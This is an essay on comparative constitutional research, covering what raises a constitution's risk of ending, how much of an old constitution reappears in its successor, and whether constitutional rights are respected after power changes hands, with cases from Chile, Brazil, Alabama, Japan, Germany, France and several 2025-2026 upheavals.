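A constitution's risk of ending averages about 3.6% a year across quiet years and years of war or revolution. Elkins and colleagues tried to estimate how much each kind of upheaval adds to that risk. They recorded wars, coups and crises in 185 countries, whether or not a constitution ended, and compared years with and without these events. If they had studied only constitutions that ended, a civil war shortly before the end would tend to look fatal, even though constitutions in other countries may have survived similar wars.

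### The model

Their event-history model starts from a baseline hazard rate that depends only on a constitution's age. It then multiplies this rate by a number, called a hazard ratio, for each circumstance that applies in that year:

hazard rate = baseline rate × ratio for the first circumstance × ratio for the second × …

A ratio of 2 doubles the risk, and a ratio of 0.5 halves it. The ratio for a coup is 2.21, so a constitution with a 3% risk in an ordinary year has a 6.6% risk after a coup. For circumstances measured on a scale, the ratio applies once for each point. Each point a country falls on the Polity scale of democracy has a ratio of 1.09, so a ten-point fall multiplies the risk by 1.09¹⁰, or about 2.4.

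New rulers may need time to write a constitution, so the model counts coups, transitions and domestic crises in the year they happen and in the next two. That window would still be too short for Chile, where Pinochet's constitution came seven years after his coup.

| Event | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 2.21 | Yes |
| Defeat in war | 1.52 | Yes |
| Shift towards authoritarian rule, per Polity point | 1.09 | Yes |
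| Shift towards democracy, per Polity point | 1.02 | No |
| Change of leader | 0.83 | Only at the 10% level |
| Domestic conflict, lowest level to highest | 45.17 | Yes |
| Each new constitution next door in the past five years | 1.12 | Yes |
| Gain of territory | 1.12 | No |
| Loss of territory | 0.89 | No |

A "yes" means there is a less than 5% probability that chance alone would produce a ratio at least this far from 1. The ratios also account for differences in wealth, ethnic diversity and constitutional design.

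### Coups, wars and crises

Coups have the clearest effect. Their ratio is 3.37 in a version of the model that leaves out constitutional design and the character of the country, so part of the danger seems to come from the kind of country that has coups.

Even so, most constitutions should survive a coup. About 3.6% of constitutions end each year, or about 10% over any three-year period. A coup raises the three-year figure to about 22%, or to about 47% if it also takes the country ten points down the Polity scale. The coup estimates are rough because the 3.6% already includes years with coups, but they fit the team's statement that over half of constitutions survive major shocks such as wars, internal violence and coups. The team does not break that share down by type of shock.

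The evidence on defeat in war is weaker. The ratio for defeat is only 1.23 in the simpler model and is not statistically significant. Defeat can bring in an occupier who oversees a new constitution, as in Japan in 1946.

The huge ratio for domestic conflict compares the top and bottom of an index that adds up assassinations, strikes, guerrilla warfare, government crises, purges, riots, revolutions and demonstrations. Few countries move that far. A rise of a tenth of the scale would increase the risk by a little under half. The estimate is also very imprecise, and its standard error implies that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 350. When the team analysed democracies and autocracies separately, domestic conflict led to new constitutions only in democracies.

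Elkins and colleagues expected a change of leader to raise the risk too. Jordan adopted a new constitution after the assassination of King Abdullah in 1951, and the Soviet Union and China wrote new ones under new leaders. But in their estimate, changes of leader are associated with lower risk, although they write that nearly all their results have the expected direction. One possible reason is that the model counts coups separately, so most of the remaining changes of leader are lawful successions, and a country that manages those probably has a working constitution.

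New constitutions also seem to spread between neighbours. Hugo Chávez credited Colombia's 1991 constitution as an inspiration for the one he introduced in Venezuela in 1999.

These ratios don't measure exactly what a coup or a war would do to a constitution chosen at random because, as the team acknowledges, a badly designed constitution may itself help cause a coup. The team also filled gaps in its data with yearly averages, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

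### Regime change without a new constitution

Regime change and constitutional change are only loosely related. Elkins and colleagues found that countries replaced their constitutions within three years of about half of all transitions towards democracy and a third of those towards authoritarian rule. Only about half of all replacements came into force within three years of a transition.

Replacements are more common around democratic transitions, but the model shows no significant effect for a shift towards democracy. The most likely explanation is that the model accounts for the coups and unrest that often accompany a transition, whereas the simple shares do not.

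Seven in ten countries that became democratic after the Second World War did so under a constitution that an authoritarian regime had written, according to research by Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo cited in *A Constitution I Am Used To?* (Couto, Lopes and Albala, 2025). Some replaced it soon afterwards and others kept it. Albertus and Menaldo think this depended on how far the old elite controlled the transition.

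Negretto (2012), in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, argues from Latin American evidence that countries replace a constitution when it keeps producing crises, when it concentrates power, or when politicians cannot adapt it through amendments or the courts. On this account, an upheaval is most likely to end a constitution that was already working badly.

Some of the risk comes from conditions outside the constitution that drafters can do little about. *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance* (Kyriacou and López Velásquez, 2015) extended the model of Elkins and colleagues and found that geography, historical legacies, and ethnic, linguistic or genetic diversity all affect the risk of failure. The original model had already linked ethnic diversity to a higher risk, which was 1.96 times as high at the most diverse end of its scale as at the least diverse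 end.

Couto and colleagues asked why some Latin American democracies kept their constitutions. They scored 17 countries yes or no on six conditions, such as whether the constitution was easy to amend, and looked for combinations found only in countries that kept theirs. Thirteen countries had kept their constitutions, and twelve of those constitutions listed more than 48 rights. Nine countries combined many rights with a short history of replacements, and five combined many rights with a constitution that was easy to adapt. Some countries fell into both groups.

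The study applies six yes-or-no conditions to few countries, and most of the 64 possible combinations never occurred. It also uses "kept" in a narrow sense. It counts Brazil as having kept its constitution, although Brazil adopted a new one in 1988 and the study dates its return to democracy to 1985. The results are therefore better evidence of how settled democracies keep a constitution than of which constitutions survive a transition.

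### Chile, 1980 to 2023

The thirteenth country was Chile. Pinochet took power in a coup in 1973, and his 1980 constitution wrote the regime's authoritarian practices into law. It contained few social rights and reflected the regime's free-market economics. When democracy returned in 1990, Chile kept the constitution and amended it. Elkins and colleagues call the amendments significant, and Couto and colleagues describe frequent attempts at further reform. But the constitution still showed Pinochet's influence, and social movements kept demanding a new one.

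In 2019 a rise in public transport fares in Santiago set off protests that spread across Chile and turned into a revolt against economic hardship. In a referendum during the Covid-19 pandemic, a large majority voted to write a new constitution. But voters rejected a first, more progressive draft in 2022 and a second draft in 2023, so the 1980 constitution, as amended, remained in force.

A majority may want to replace a constitution even when no particular replacement has majority support. Each time Chileans turned down a draft, they were left with the constitution that most of them had voted to replace. This protects an old constitution whenever its opponents have to agree on a successor and win a vote for it, but not when a ruler can simply announce a new one.

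In Couto and colleagues' explanation of Chile's outcome, mass protest and the constitution's origins in a dictatorship favoured replacement, while power-sharing institutions, a workable amendment procedure and a short history of replacements favoured keeping it. This is plausible, but the study can't test it because no other country in it has the same combination. When they reran the analysis as if Chile had adopted a new constitution, mass protest and a shortage of rights accounted for most of the region's replacements, so their method could have explained either result.

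### Brazil, 1934 to 1937

Brazil's constitution of 1934 was much more democratic than Pinochet's, but it lasted only three years, while Pinochet's has lasted more than forty. It was modelled on Germany's Weimar constitution, extended political rights to most Brazilians, and strengthened the courts and the legislature. It also barred President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938. In 1937 Vargas declared it void and replaced it with one that gave him more power and more time in office.

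Elkins and colleagues say the constitution ended quickly because few people were ready to defend a document that had been in force for so short a time. Mexico's 1917 constitution also limits presidents to one term, but it had enormous public respect, and no president has managed to break that limit.

Vargas's decision fits their general account of how constitutions end. Executives sometimes want more power than the constitution allows, and a war or crisis can make its limits harder to bear. An executive who decides to exceed them can amend or reinterpret the constitution, or suspend or replace it. The choice depends on how hard the constitution is to amend and who is likely to resist. In Peru in 1993 and Venezuela in 1999, presidents who faced opposition in the legislature replaced the constitution and got longer terms. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had enough support to amend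 theirs so they could run again, and those constitutions survived.

The person already in office can therefore end a constitution without any outside shock. A constitution can also survive because it allowed what it was supposed to prevent.

### Upheavals of 2025 and 2026

In four recent cases, the outcomes ranged from a constitution left in place to one replaced outright. These cases are too few, and too far from a complete list, to show how often upheavals end constitutions.

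**Nepal**'s 2015 constitution stayed in force after protests led by young people on 8 and 9 September 2025 brought down the government. The new government under Balendra Shah set up a task force on amendments. The ruling party wanted a fundamental overhaul, including a directly elected head of government, according to Nepali Times' *Making amends*. The Kathmandu Post's *Constitution review mired in political debate as parties fail to agree* (2026) reports that a year after the protests, the parties still could not agree on how much to change. As in Chile, disagreement about what should replace the existing constitution was protecting it.

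**Madagascar's** ruler, Colonel Randrianirina, suspended the country's 2010 constitution but continued to cite it. On taking power, he promised a referendum on a new constitution within two years, TRT Afrika reported. In March 2026 he dismissed the prime minister and cabinet, and his office said this was in accordance with the constitution but did not explain how (Mbuthia, 2026, *Madagascar's junta leader claims suspension of government is in accordance with constitution*).

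The High Constitutional Court has also continued to apply the 2010 text, though flexibly. The constitution requires a presidential election within 60 days of a vacancy, but in November 2025 the court accepted that the authorities could postpone it. A year later the court advised that a referendum could adopt an entirely new constitution, even though the existing one provides only for revisions. The court's condition, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar: Référendum* (2026), is that the authorities follow the existing amendment procedure, which requires three-quarters of the members of both houses to approve the text before the public votes. If the authorities follow that procedure, the new constitution would count as an amendment of the old one under Elkins and colleagues' rule. The referendum has become the main vote planned for 2027, and a presidential election that year looks less likely,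 according to allAfrica's *Madagascar: Calendrier Electoral* (2026).

**Guinea-Bissau** went from a suspended constitution to a new text in nine months. The army seized power on 26 November 2025, before officials could announce the result of a presidential election. International IDEA (2025) described the constitution as suspended, but WAVN's *Guinea-Bissau Military Sets One-Year Transition After Collapse of Constitutional Order* reports that the junta's transitional charter kept parts of it in force. On 30 August 2026 the junta held a referendum on a text that lets the president appoint and dismiss the prime minister and cuts parliament from 102 seats to 65. Officials reported 70% in favour on a turnout above 50%. DW's *Guinea-Bissau referendum tests democratic future* (2026) reports that the opposition, which had called for a boycott, disputed the turnout and argued that bodies created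 after a coup had no authority to rewrite the constitution.

The changes to Guinea-Bissau's 1984 constitution look more like a replacement, because the junta's transitional council drafted them, though ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional Referendum in Guinea-Bissau* calls them amendments. The junta has indefinitely postponed the elections it had promised for 6 December 2026, according to *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch, les militaires verrouillent le pouvoir* (Ndong, 2026).

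**Niger's** military rulers, who seized power in 2023, replaced the constitution in March 2025 with a charter for a five-year transition. They can extend the transition if they judge that security requires it, and they dissolved every political party, according to International IDEA's *Junta adopts "flexible" transition plan, dissolves political parties* (2025). On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta in the capital for several hours in an apparent coup attempt. The junta that had introduced the charter regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

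## How much of the old constitution reappears in the new one?

A country's new constitution usually covers much the same topics as the one it replaces. Elkins, in *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (2008), calculated that a new constitution and its predecessor match on 81% of topics, meaning that both cover the topic or both leave it out. But two constitutions from different countries match on 70%, so inheritance explains less of the resemblance than the 81% suggests.

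### How researchers score similarity

Elkins used a list of 112 topics that constitutions have historically covered, from the selection of the executive to the regulation of telecommunications and the national motto. The similarity score is the share of these topics that two constitutions either both include or both leave out. Suppose the old constitution covers 60 topics and the new one covers 70, with 55 in common. Five topics have disappeared and fifteen are new, so the two differ on 20. They agree on the other 92, of which both include 55 and both leave out 37, so the score is 82%.

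Scores for pairs of countries range from 41%, for Mozambique's 2004 constitution and Liberia's 1825 constitution, to 97%, for Bolivia's 1948 constitution and Venezuela's 1857 constitution. If an unrelated constitution scores 70% and an exact match scores 100%, a country's previous constitution, at 81%, is about 37% of the way from unrelated to identical.

Even that may overstate how much new constitutions inherit from old ones. The 70% average includes pairs written almost two centuries apart, whereas a constitution and its predecessor are usually written closer together, when drafting fashions are similar. The French constitution of 1791 matched the American one, then two years old, on 72% of topics, but the French constitution of 1958 matched the little-changed American text on only 58%.

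The score's main weakness is that it doesn't measure a constitution's rules on each topic. If the old constitution allows presidents one term and the new one allows five, the score stays the same because both cover term limits. If the new one drops the limit, the score falls by less than one percentage point. Elkins expects constitutions that cover the same topics to have similar rules on them, but the score can't show whether they do.

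In their 2007 paper, Elkins and colleagues used a different measure, the correlation between two constitutions across 92 coded attributes. A correlation of 1 means the attributes match perfectly, and 0 means knowing one constitution doesn't help predict the other. On average, a constitution's correlation with its predecessor is 0.53 after a replacement and 0.98 after a year of amendments. The 0.53 can't be compared directly with a similarity score of 81%, because the two are on different scales. For example, the imaginary pair above agree on 82% of topics but have a correlation of about 0.65.

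Amendments can add up, as they did in Norway. If each year's amendments were independent of earlier ones, about 31 years with amendments would lower the correlation to 0.53, the same level as after a single replacement. But amendments often return to the same clauses, so the drift is probably slower.

### Small replacements and large amendments

Law and Whalen (2020), in *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, used software to compare the texts before and after more than 1,000 constitutional changes over a fifteen-year period. Replacements changed a larger share of the text on average than amendments. But most changes of either kind were fairly small, and the label did not reliably indicate their size. Some amendments rewrote so much that they amounted to replacements. It was more common for countries to announce a new constitution that differed little from the old one.

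The changes also tended to be larger when more time had passed since the previous constitution. Countries that often adopt new constitutions change less each time, according to the same research, as cited in Mazzone and Tecimer's *Interconstitutionalism* (2022). A count of replacements can therefore make a country's law look much less stable than it was. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions, but its 1924 constitution matched the 1908 one on 97% of topics.

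Over a longer period, small changes to a country's constitution can still add up to a large one. In *The Evolution of National Constitutions*, Abramson and Barber turned the Comparative Constitutions Project's data into a long list of yes-or-no features. They then placed every constitution on a single scale, using a statistical model that normally estimates students' ability from their test answers. More than a third of the variation on this scale comes from changes within countries over time, and the rest from differences between countries. During the twentieth century, constitutions converged on a form that divides power among several institutions and lists many specific rights to things the state should provide.

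This can be true even if each new constitution has a high similarity score with the one it replaced. A country that keeps four-fifths of the topics in its constitution each time could have a very different constitution after five replacements.

### After a revolution

Constitutions adopted after revolutions look much like other new constitutions, even though revolutionaries often promise to start afresh. Researchers compared 36 post-revolutionary constitutions with 162 adopted without a revolution. They matched countries that had been similar beforehand and looked at what changed. They found some evidence that the post-revolutionary constitutions were easier to amend, but otherwise the two groups were similar in design.

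Countries that adopted a constitution after a revolution were, however, more likely to become democratic, with strong evidence across several measures of democracy. Both results held when the researchers left out revolutions that ended colonial rule or came with the fall of the Soviet Union. Since the documents were so alike, the revolution probably did more for democracy than the constitution did.

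Because of gaps in the data, each comparison of constitutional design included only 16 to 21 of the revolutions, too few to rule out moderate differences. The comparisons are also with other new constitutions, not with the ones the revolutions overthrew. But if ordinary replacements keep most of the old topics and revolutionary constitutions have a similar design, revolutionary constitutions probably keep most of the old topics too.

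### Alabama's six constitutions

*Sticky Legacies* (Miller, Aroca and colleagues, 2016) compares the wording of American state constitutions section by section between 1776 and 1907. It counts the words that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one version of a section into another, divides that count by the length of the longer version, and subtracts the result from 1. Identical sections score 1, and a section with no counterpart scores 0. Like the list of topics, this measure can miss important changes. Changing "may" to "shall" in a twenty-word section turns a permission into a duty, but the section still scores 0.95.

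By 1907, 99% of the sections in the original United States Constitution were still there, some of them reworded. The figure was 96% for Minnesota's first constitution, from 1857, and 47% for Alabama's, from 1819. No section of New Jersey's 1776 constitution remained word for word.

Alabama adopted five more constitutions after its first. Of the first constitution's 117 sections, 14 remained word for word in 1907, 41 remained in altered form, and 62 were gone. The state had also added 227 sections by then, so the surviving sections made up only about a fifth of the constitution in force in 1907. An old clause can survive but lose much of its importance as new rules are added.

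The least disruptive of the five replacements was the constitution Alabama adopted when it left the United States in 1861. Its typical section was identical to the one in the previous constitution. As in most of the seceding states, the main changes were to replace the name of the United States with that of the Confederacy and to strengthen the protection of slavery. The scores alone would therefore suggest almost perfect continuity, even though the constitution was written to keep people enslaved under a new government.

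The large changes came after the South lost the Civil War. Before readmitting the former Confederate states, Congress required all of them except Tennessee to write new constitutions that met federal conditions. In Alabama, the typical section scored below 0.5 in the constitutions of 1865 and 1868. White Southerners then regained control and replaced the constitution again in 1875. The typical score that year was zero, meaning that at least half the sections in the comparison were new or gone. Alabama's text therefore changed little at secession, when the same people stayed in power, but a great deal when their opponents took power and when they regained it.

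### Constitutions written under occupation

An occupying army can make a country write a new constitution, but most occupations have not led to one. Elkins found 107 cases since 1789 in which one or more states occupied another, leaving out colonial rule and multilateral forces. Only 26 led to a new constitution during the occupation or within two years of its end. Those 26 produced 42 constitutions, because some countries adopted several. Twelve of the 42 came after the occupier had left, so it may have had little to do with them.

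| Constitutions compared | Average similarity score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Two different countries, no occupation | 70% | 41%, 97% |
| New constitution and its predecessor | 81% | – |
| Occupation constitution and its predecessor | 80% | 62%, 97% |
| Occupation constitution and the occupier's own | 75% | 58%, 88% |

On average, occupied countries kept about as much of their previous constitution as other countries did, and moved only slightly towards the occupier's. Albania's 1939 constitution was the closest match to its occupier's, Italy's. Hungary's communist constitution of 1949 departed furthest from its predecessor. The averages cover only some of the 42 cases, because Elkins had data on 29 of the occupiers' constitutions and 22 of the predecessors.

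Two of Afghanistan's constitutions date from foreign occupations, and both resembled the previous Afghan constitution more closely than the occupier's. The 1987 constitution, written under Soviet occupation, matched the Soviet constitution on 67% of topics and its predecessor on 82%. The 2004 constitution, adopted under American occupation, matched the American constitution on 58% and its predecessor on 80%. The American figure is low partly because the United States Constitution is old and short, and leaves out many topics that modern constitutions cover.

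Japan is the best-known case. In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the American occupation, gave his staff a week to draft a constitution. The result matched the American constitution on 73% of topics and Japan's Meiji constitution of 1889 on 81%. Elkins takes this as a sign of how Japanese the document was. But of the 62 constitutions then in force that Elkins could compare with it, seven foreign ones were more similar to it than the Meiji constitution was. The score also doesn't reflect the most important changes. Both constitutions deal with the emperor, for example, but the Meiji constitution made him sovereign and the new one made him a symbol of the state.

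One of the three requirements MacArthur gave his staff was that Japan disarm, and this became Article 9, the "peace clause". Other occupiers also concentrated on a few provisions that served their interests. Haiti's constitution of 1918, written under American occupation, made it easier for foreigners to own land, and Iraq's made it easier to approve oil agreements with the United States. Elkins suggests that this may be a sensible strategy, because a constitution copied wholesale is unlikely to last.

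Constitutions written under occupation have a life expectancy of 13 years, compared with 17 for all constitutions on the same estimate. Excluding the years under the occupier's protection, the figure is five. Keeping most of the old topics evidently did not make these constitutions secure. Japan's was an exception, having gone 62 years without an amendment by 2008. Elkins thinks American military protection may have helped preserve it. The post-war constitutions of Austria and Italy also lasted, as did Mexico's of 1867 and Paraguay's of 1870.

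### Old constitutions in court

A constitution can also influence the law after it has been replaced, because judges use it to interpret its successor. Mazzone and Tecimer call this practice interconstitutionalism and find it in many countries.

Some new constitutions explicitly carry over parts of old ones. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 incorporates five articles on religion from the Weimar constitution of 1919. France's constitution of 1958 affirms the country's attachment to the preamble of its 1946 constitution, which refers to "fundamental principles recognized by the laws of the Republic". The Constitutional Council has relied on these references to protect rights that the 1958 text does not spell out, including privacy and freedom of association.

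Judges also carry old meanings into new constitutions without being instructed to. Georgia has had ten constitutions. Its constitution of 1983 says that nobody can be compelled to give self-incriminating testimony, a clause that first appeared in 1877 and that later constitutions repeated without material change. In *Elliott v. State* (2019), the state's Supreme Court had to decide whether prosecutors could tell a jury that a driver had refused a breath test. The court presumed that the clause still meant what it had meant in 1877, when it covered incriminating acts as well as words, and ruled that prosecutors could not use the refusal. Georgia's courts also presume that a repeated clause keeps any settled interpretation that earlier judges gave it, so people who copy an old clause into a new constitution may also adopt a century of case law.

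Continuity of this kind can favour a discredited regime. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993, which ended apartheid, let provincial and local courts review any law in their area except an Act of Parliament. One of these courts held that the apartheid legislature did not count as a parliament because it had never represented most South Africans. In *Zantsi v. Council of State, Ciskei* (1995), the new Constitutional Court disagreed because the interim constitution treated the apartheid constitution of 1983 as its predecessor and preserved many of the old institutions and laws. The apartheid legislature's acts were therefore Acts of Parliament, and the provincial and local courts could not review them.

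Mazzone and Tecimer conclude that even drafters who want to break with the past find it hard to do so. Their cases are examples of what courts do, so they can't establish how often courts do it. Most come from courts working under a settled government. Pakistan's Supreme Court, by contrast, let the old constitution's rights lapse after the 1958 coup.

### Why so much carries over

One explanation is that drafters copy from the same models. In *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress*, Rutherford, Lupu and colleagues compared the wording of 194 national constitutions and found that they fall into four groups. Three correspond largely to the former British, French and Spanish empires, and the fourth includes most of the former Soviet Union along with Scandinavian and Middle Eastern countries. If a country's old and new constitutions both follow the same foreign template, they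 will resemble each other even if the drafters of the new one never looked at the old one. Japan's constitution, which was closer to seven foreign constitutions than to its predecessor, fits this explanation well.

Constitutions that share wording can still differ in content. When Rutherford and colleagues ranked countries by how similar their constitutions' wording was and again by how many provisions they shared, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.23.

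Drafters also keep old text out of habit. The National Constitution Center, an educational institution, asked three teams of scholars (conservative, progressive and libertarian) to write a constitution for the United States from scratch. All three chose to revise the existing one instead. The scholars had no offices or property to protect, so their choice probably reflected respect for a familiar text, or the convenience of starting from one.

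A third explanation is that people who did well under the old constitution are often still powerful enough to shape the new one. Fiji's 1990 constitution gave immunity to members of the military who took part in the 1987 coup, and barred parliament from amending that provision. Fiji replaced its constitution in 1997 and 2013, and kept the immunity both times.

If an upheaval removes a country's whole elite, clauses that come from a shared template could well return, because the new drafters would probably consult the same models, but clauses that survive because they protect particular people are likely to disappear once those people lose power. None of these studies separates the two effects. A similarity score counts both kinds of clause equally, and it doesn't measure whether the new government obeys the clauses it keeps.

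## Do constitutional rights still protect people after power changes hands?

Hungary's communist constitution of 1949 promised freedom of speech and assembly, yet Hungary had the lowest score of any country in the 1950s on a measure of how well governments keep to their constitutions. In the 1990s, Lithuania and the Czech Republic, which had adopted new constitutions after communist rule ended, shared the highest score. The new constitutions may have helped, but so much else had changed that it is hard to tell how much.

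### How researchers count broken promises

Researchers measure compliance by comparing what each constitution guarantees with what the government does. David Law and Mila Versteeg made the first large comparison in *Sham Constitutions* (2013). They read 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010, and recorded which of 15 rights each one guaranteed, from a ban on torture to a right to health. For government behaviour, they relied mainly on a database of human rights ratings that begins in 1981.

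*The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) scores governments on how well they respect the rights their constitutions promise. A government earns up to one point for each promised right, and its score is the total divided by the number of rights promised. For example, if a constitution promises ten rights and the government fully respects four, half-respects four and ignores two, it earns six points out of ten and scores 0.6.

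Law summarised an early version of the results in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012). Sudan had the worst record, closely followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda did not make the worst 25, although a Ugandan law lecturer had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce". Law added that countries which promise little do not rank too badly, however they behave. The ranking presumably took account of the number of promises broken as well as the share kept, because on the share alone a country that promised two rights and broke both would score zero.

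Some of the 15 rights were hard to score. Law and Versteeg used life expectancy to judge the right to health and literacy to judge the right to education, so a poor country could fail even if its government had done nothing wrong.

The newer database covers 14 rules, such as free speech, judicial independence and protection from torture, in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Its data on how governments behave come from V-Dem, a project that asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions in the countries they know. A government scores 1 for a rule it promises and keeps, 0 for one it promises and breaks, and 0.5 for one the constitution leaves out. A ruler who deletes a right he was already violating therefore raises the score from 0 to 0.5 without making anyone safer.

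On this measure, compliance rose around the world at about the time the Cold War ended. It correlates strongly with democracy (0.72) and only weakly with income per person (0.26). Military dictatorships have the worst record. In Turkey, compliance slumped after coups.

Compliance can also decline without one. Gutmann and colleagues report large falls in Poland and Hungary during the 2010s, and falls in India and the United States. Poland kept its 1997 constitution throughout. Such a decline may harm the economy, though it is unclear by how much. Metelska-Szaniawska, Lewczuk and Mętrak (2025), in *Economic consequences of respecting and violating constitutions revisited*, cite evidence that countries which comply more have higher incomes, but note that this evidence does not separate short-run from long-run effects. The difference matters because a ruler who expects to be gone in five years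 may care only about the short run.

These scores depend on expert judgement, and the wording of the question matters a great deal. V-Dem also asks its experts directly whether members of the government respect the constitution, and their answers now rate China's compliance above that of the United States. Gutmann and colleagues find this ranking difficult to justify. The measure they built uses answers to narrower questions, such as whether the authorities allow peaceful assemblies.

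### The text or the politics?

In *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt tested whether replacing a constitution improves a government's compliance, using the same 175 countries. They compared compliance in the five years before and after each constitutional change, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Compliance rose after new constitutions for all four groups of rules they examined, but hardly changed after amendments.

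Governments did not achieve this by promising less. On average, a new constitution contained over one more of the 14 rules than the one before it.

The gain is small, however. In the year after a new constitution is adopted, compliance rises by about 0.06, where scores in the database have a standard deviation of 1. The gap between Hungary in the 1950s and Lithuania in the 1990s is 3.6, about sixty times as large. Part of the gain may also be a recovery, because compliance falls by a total of about 0.07 over the year before adoption and the year of adoption, though neither fall is statistically significant.

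The scoring could explain some of the rest. If a government already tolerates free speech and then writes it into the constitution, its score on that rule goes from 0.5 to 1 even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

A change in the regime seems to matter more than a change in the constitution's text. Gutmann and colleagues found no significant improvement in countries that were autocratic after the new constitution. Established democracies improved, but at about the same pace as before. Only countries that were becoming democratic clearly departed from their earlier trend. When the team estimated the two effects together, a new constitution still had an effect, but the effect of becoming a democracy was about three times as large.

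Hungary's 1989 rewrite supports the same conclusion. Communist rule was ending, and compliance rose about as sharply in 1990 as it did in Poland, even though the rewrite was formally an amendment and amendments had almost no effect on average.

Revolutions may also improve compliance. Gutmann and colleagues cite a study of 15 constitutions that followed revolutions between 1976 and 2010. The study found significantly higher compliance afterwards. But those revolutions tended to change who governed and how, so the same difficulty applies.

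### Rights with an organisation behind them

Averages over 14 rules can hide large differences between rights. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) examined six political rights and proposed that the important difference is whether people exercise a right through an organisation. A constitution that protects trade unions helps create organisations with members, money and lawyers, which will fight for the right because they can't exist without it. By contrast, nobody in particular has the job of defending free speech. In terms of Weingast's game, an organisation solves much of the problem of coordinating resistance.

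*How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) combines worldwide statistics with survey experiments and case studies of Colombia, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and Tunisia. The review essay *Empirical constitutional studies* reports the book's finding that rights that empower organisations such as unions and churches made a tangible difference, while individual rights were ineffective.

The ban on torture is an individual right of this kind. Its victims are often isolated and unpopular, and Good Authority's *The failure of constitutional torture prohibitions* points out that torture can have wide public support, especially when people fear terrorism. Some governments also cannot control their police, and others never meant to honor the ban.

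We can't tell from the statistics whether the right or the organisation came first. Tunisia's main trade union federation dates from 1946, ten years before independence. A union that is already strong may be able both to get its rights into a constitution and to defend them without one. Countries with strong unions would then have both a clause protecting union rights and a good record of respecting them, even if the clause had no effect. The distinction between organisational and individual rights is also unclear in some cases, because newspapers are organisations that depend on free expression, and civil rights groups exist to defend people who have no organisation of their own.

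If the theory is right, constitutional rights can still help people living under a new ruler. Many autocrats keep a liberal bill of rights alongside sweeping executive powers. According to the website Summary, Judgment, well-organised groups can use those rights even where judges are not independent, because a government that wants to appear to follow the rules finds it hard to ignore a group that catches it breaking them. This depends on the government caring how it looks and allowing the group to exist.

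### Can a constitution promise too much?

The median country's constitution contained 24 of the 102 rights on the Comparative Constitutions Project's list in 1946 and 44 in 2018. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that long lists of rights can make protection worse. No government has the resources to fulfil every right at once, and rights conflict with each other, so those in power can choose between them and violate one in the name of another. This makes it harder for citizens to agree that the constitution has been broken.

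Russia's 1993 constitution, which a reforming government introduced and Vladimir Putin inherited, has one of the longer lists of rights. Putin's government cited the protection of children and the family, freedom of religion and human dignity to justify restricting free speech and undermining gender equality. In 2013, for example, Russia banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" among minors in the name of protecting children. Putin didn't need to delete the liberal clauses, because he could cite some of them to restrict the rights in others.

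To test whether this pattern is general, Chilton and Versteeg compared 96 new constitutions, 23 with at least 55 rights and 73 with fewer. They tracked each country's human rights score, which mostly reflects abuses such as torture, killings and political imprisonment. The two groups' scores had followed similar paths before the new constitutions. Afterwards, the countries with long lists of rights did substantially worse, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

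Chilton and Versteeg say this comparison can't establish cause, because countries weren't assigned long lists at random. Many of the longest lists are also recent, so the comparison is partly between different periods. The sample includes only constitutions that went at least ten years without being replaced, which excludes many written in the most turbulent conditions. In the compliance database, the number of promises is almost unrelated to how well a government keeps them. The two results are compatible, because a government can respect the same share of a longer list while torturing more people. The evidence from Russia on how a long list can harm rights is stronger than the statistical evidence that long lists usually do.

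### Germany, 1933 to 1945

The Weimar constitution of 1919 allowed the president to suspend seven of its rights temporarily in an emergency, including personal liberty, free expression and freedom of association. On 28 February 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor and a day after a fire gutted the parliament building, President Paul von Hindenburg suspended all seven "until further notice". They remained suspended until the Nazi regime fell.

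On 23 March parliament voted 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The vote met the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment, but the police had arrested many opposition deputies or driven them into hiding. The regime never formally repealed the constitution and had no reason to, because the suspension and the Act had removed every limit that mattered.

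Most organisations did not resist the Nazis for long. Germany had one of the largest labour movements in the world, and the constitution had protected it, but stormtroopers occupied the trade unions' offices on 2 May 1933. On 14 July the government made the Nazi party the only legal one. The churches kept more independence. Bishop Clemens von Galen's sermons against the murder of disabled people probably helped persuade Hitler to order a halt to the central killing programme in August 1941, though the killing continued by other means.

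### France, 1794 to 1804

Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rose in revolt in 1791, and French officials there proclaimed emancipation in 1793. On 4 February 1794 the National Convention in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies and declared the people living there French citizens, whatever their colour. The constitution of 1795 made the colonies subject to the same constitutional law as France, and its declaration of rights stated that a person could not be sold.

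Napoleon Bonaparte took power in a coup in November 1799. The constitution that followed a month later had no declaration of rights and put the colonies under special laws. It removed the legal obstacle to bringing back slavery, though it did not mention slavery. A law of 20 May 1802 kept slavery in the colonies that Britain was about to return, such as Martinique, where British occupation had prevented abolition. In July the government ordered slavery restored in Guadeloupe, where people had been free for eight years.

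Whether former slaves stayed free then depended on who had an army. In Guadeloupe, French troops had already crushed an uprising led by Louis Delgrès, an officer of colour, who blew himself up with his followers rather than surrender. In Saint-Domingue, former slaves defeated the French expedition and declared the independent state of Haiti on 1 January 1804. The same decree had freed people in both places, but those in Guadeloupe had to wait until 1848 for France to abolish slavery again.

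### Afghanistan after August 2021

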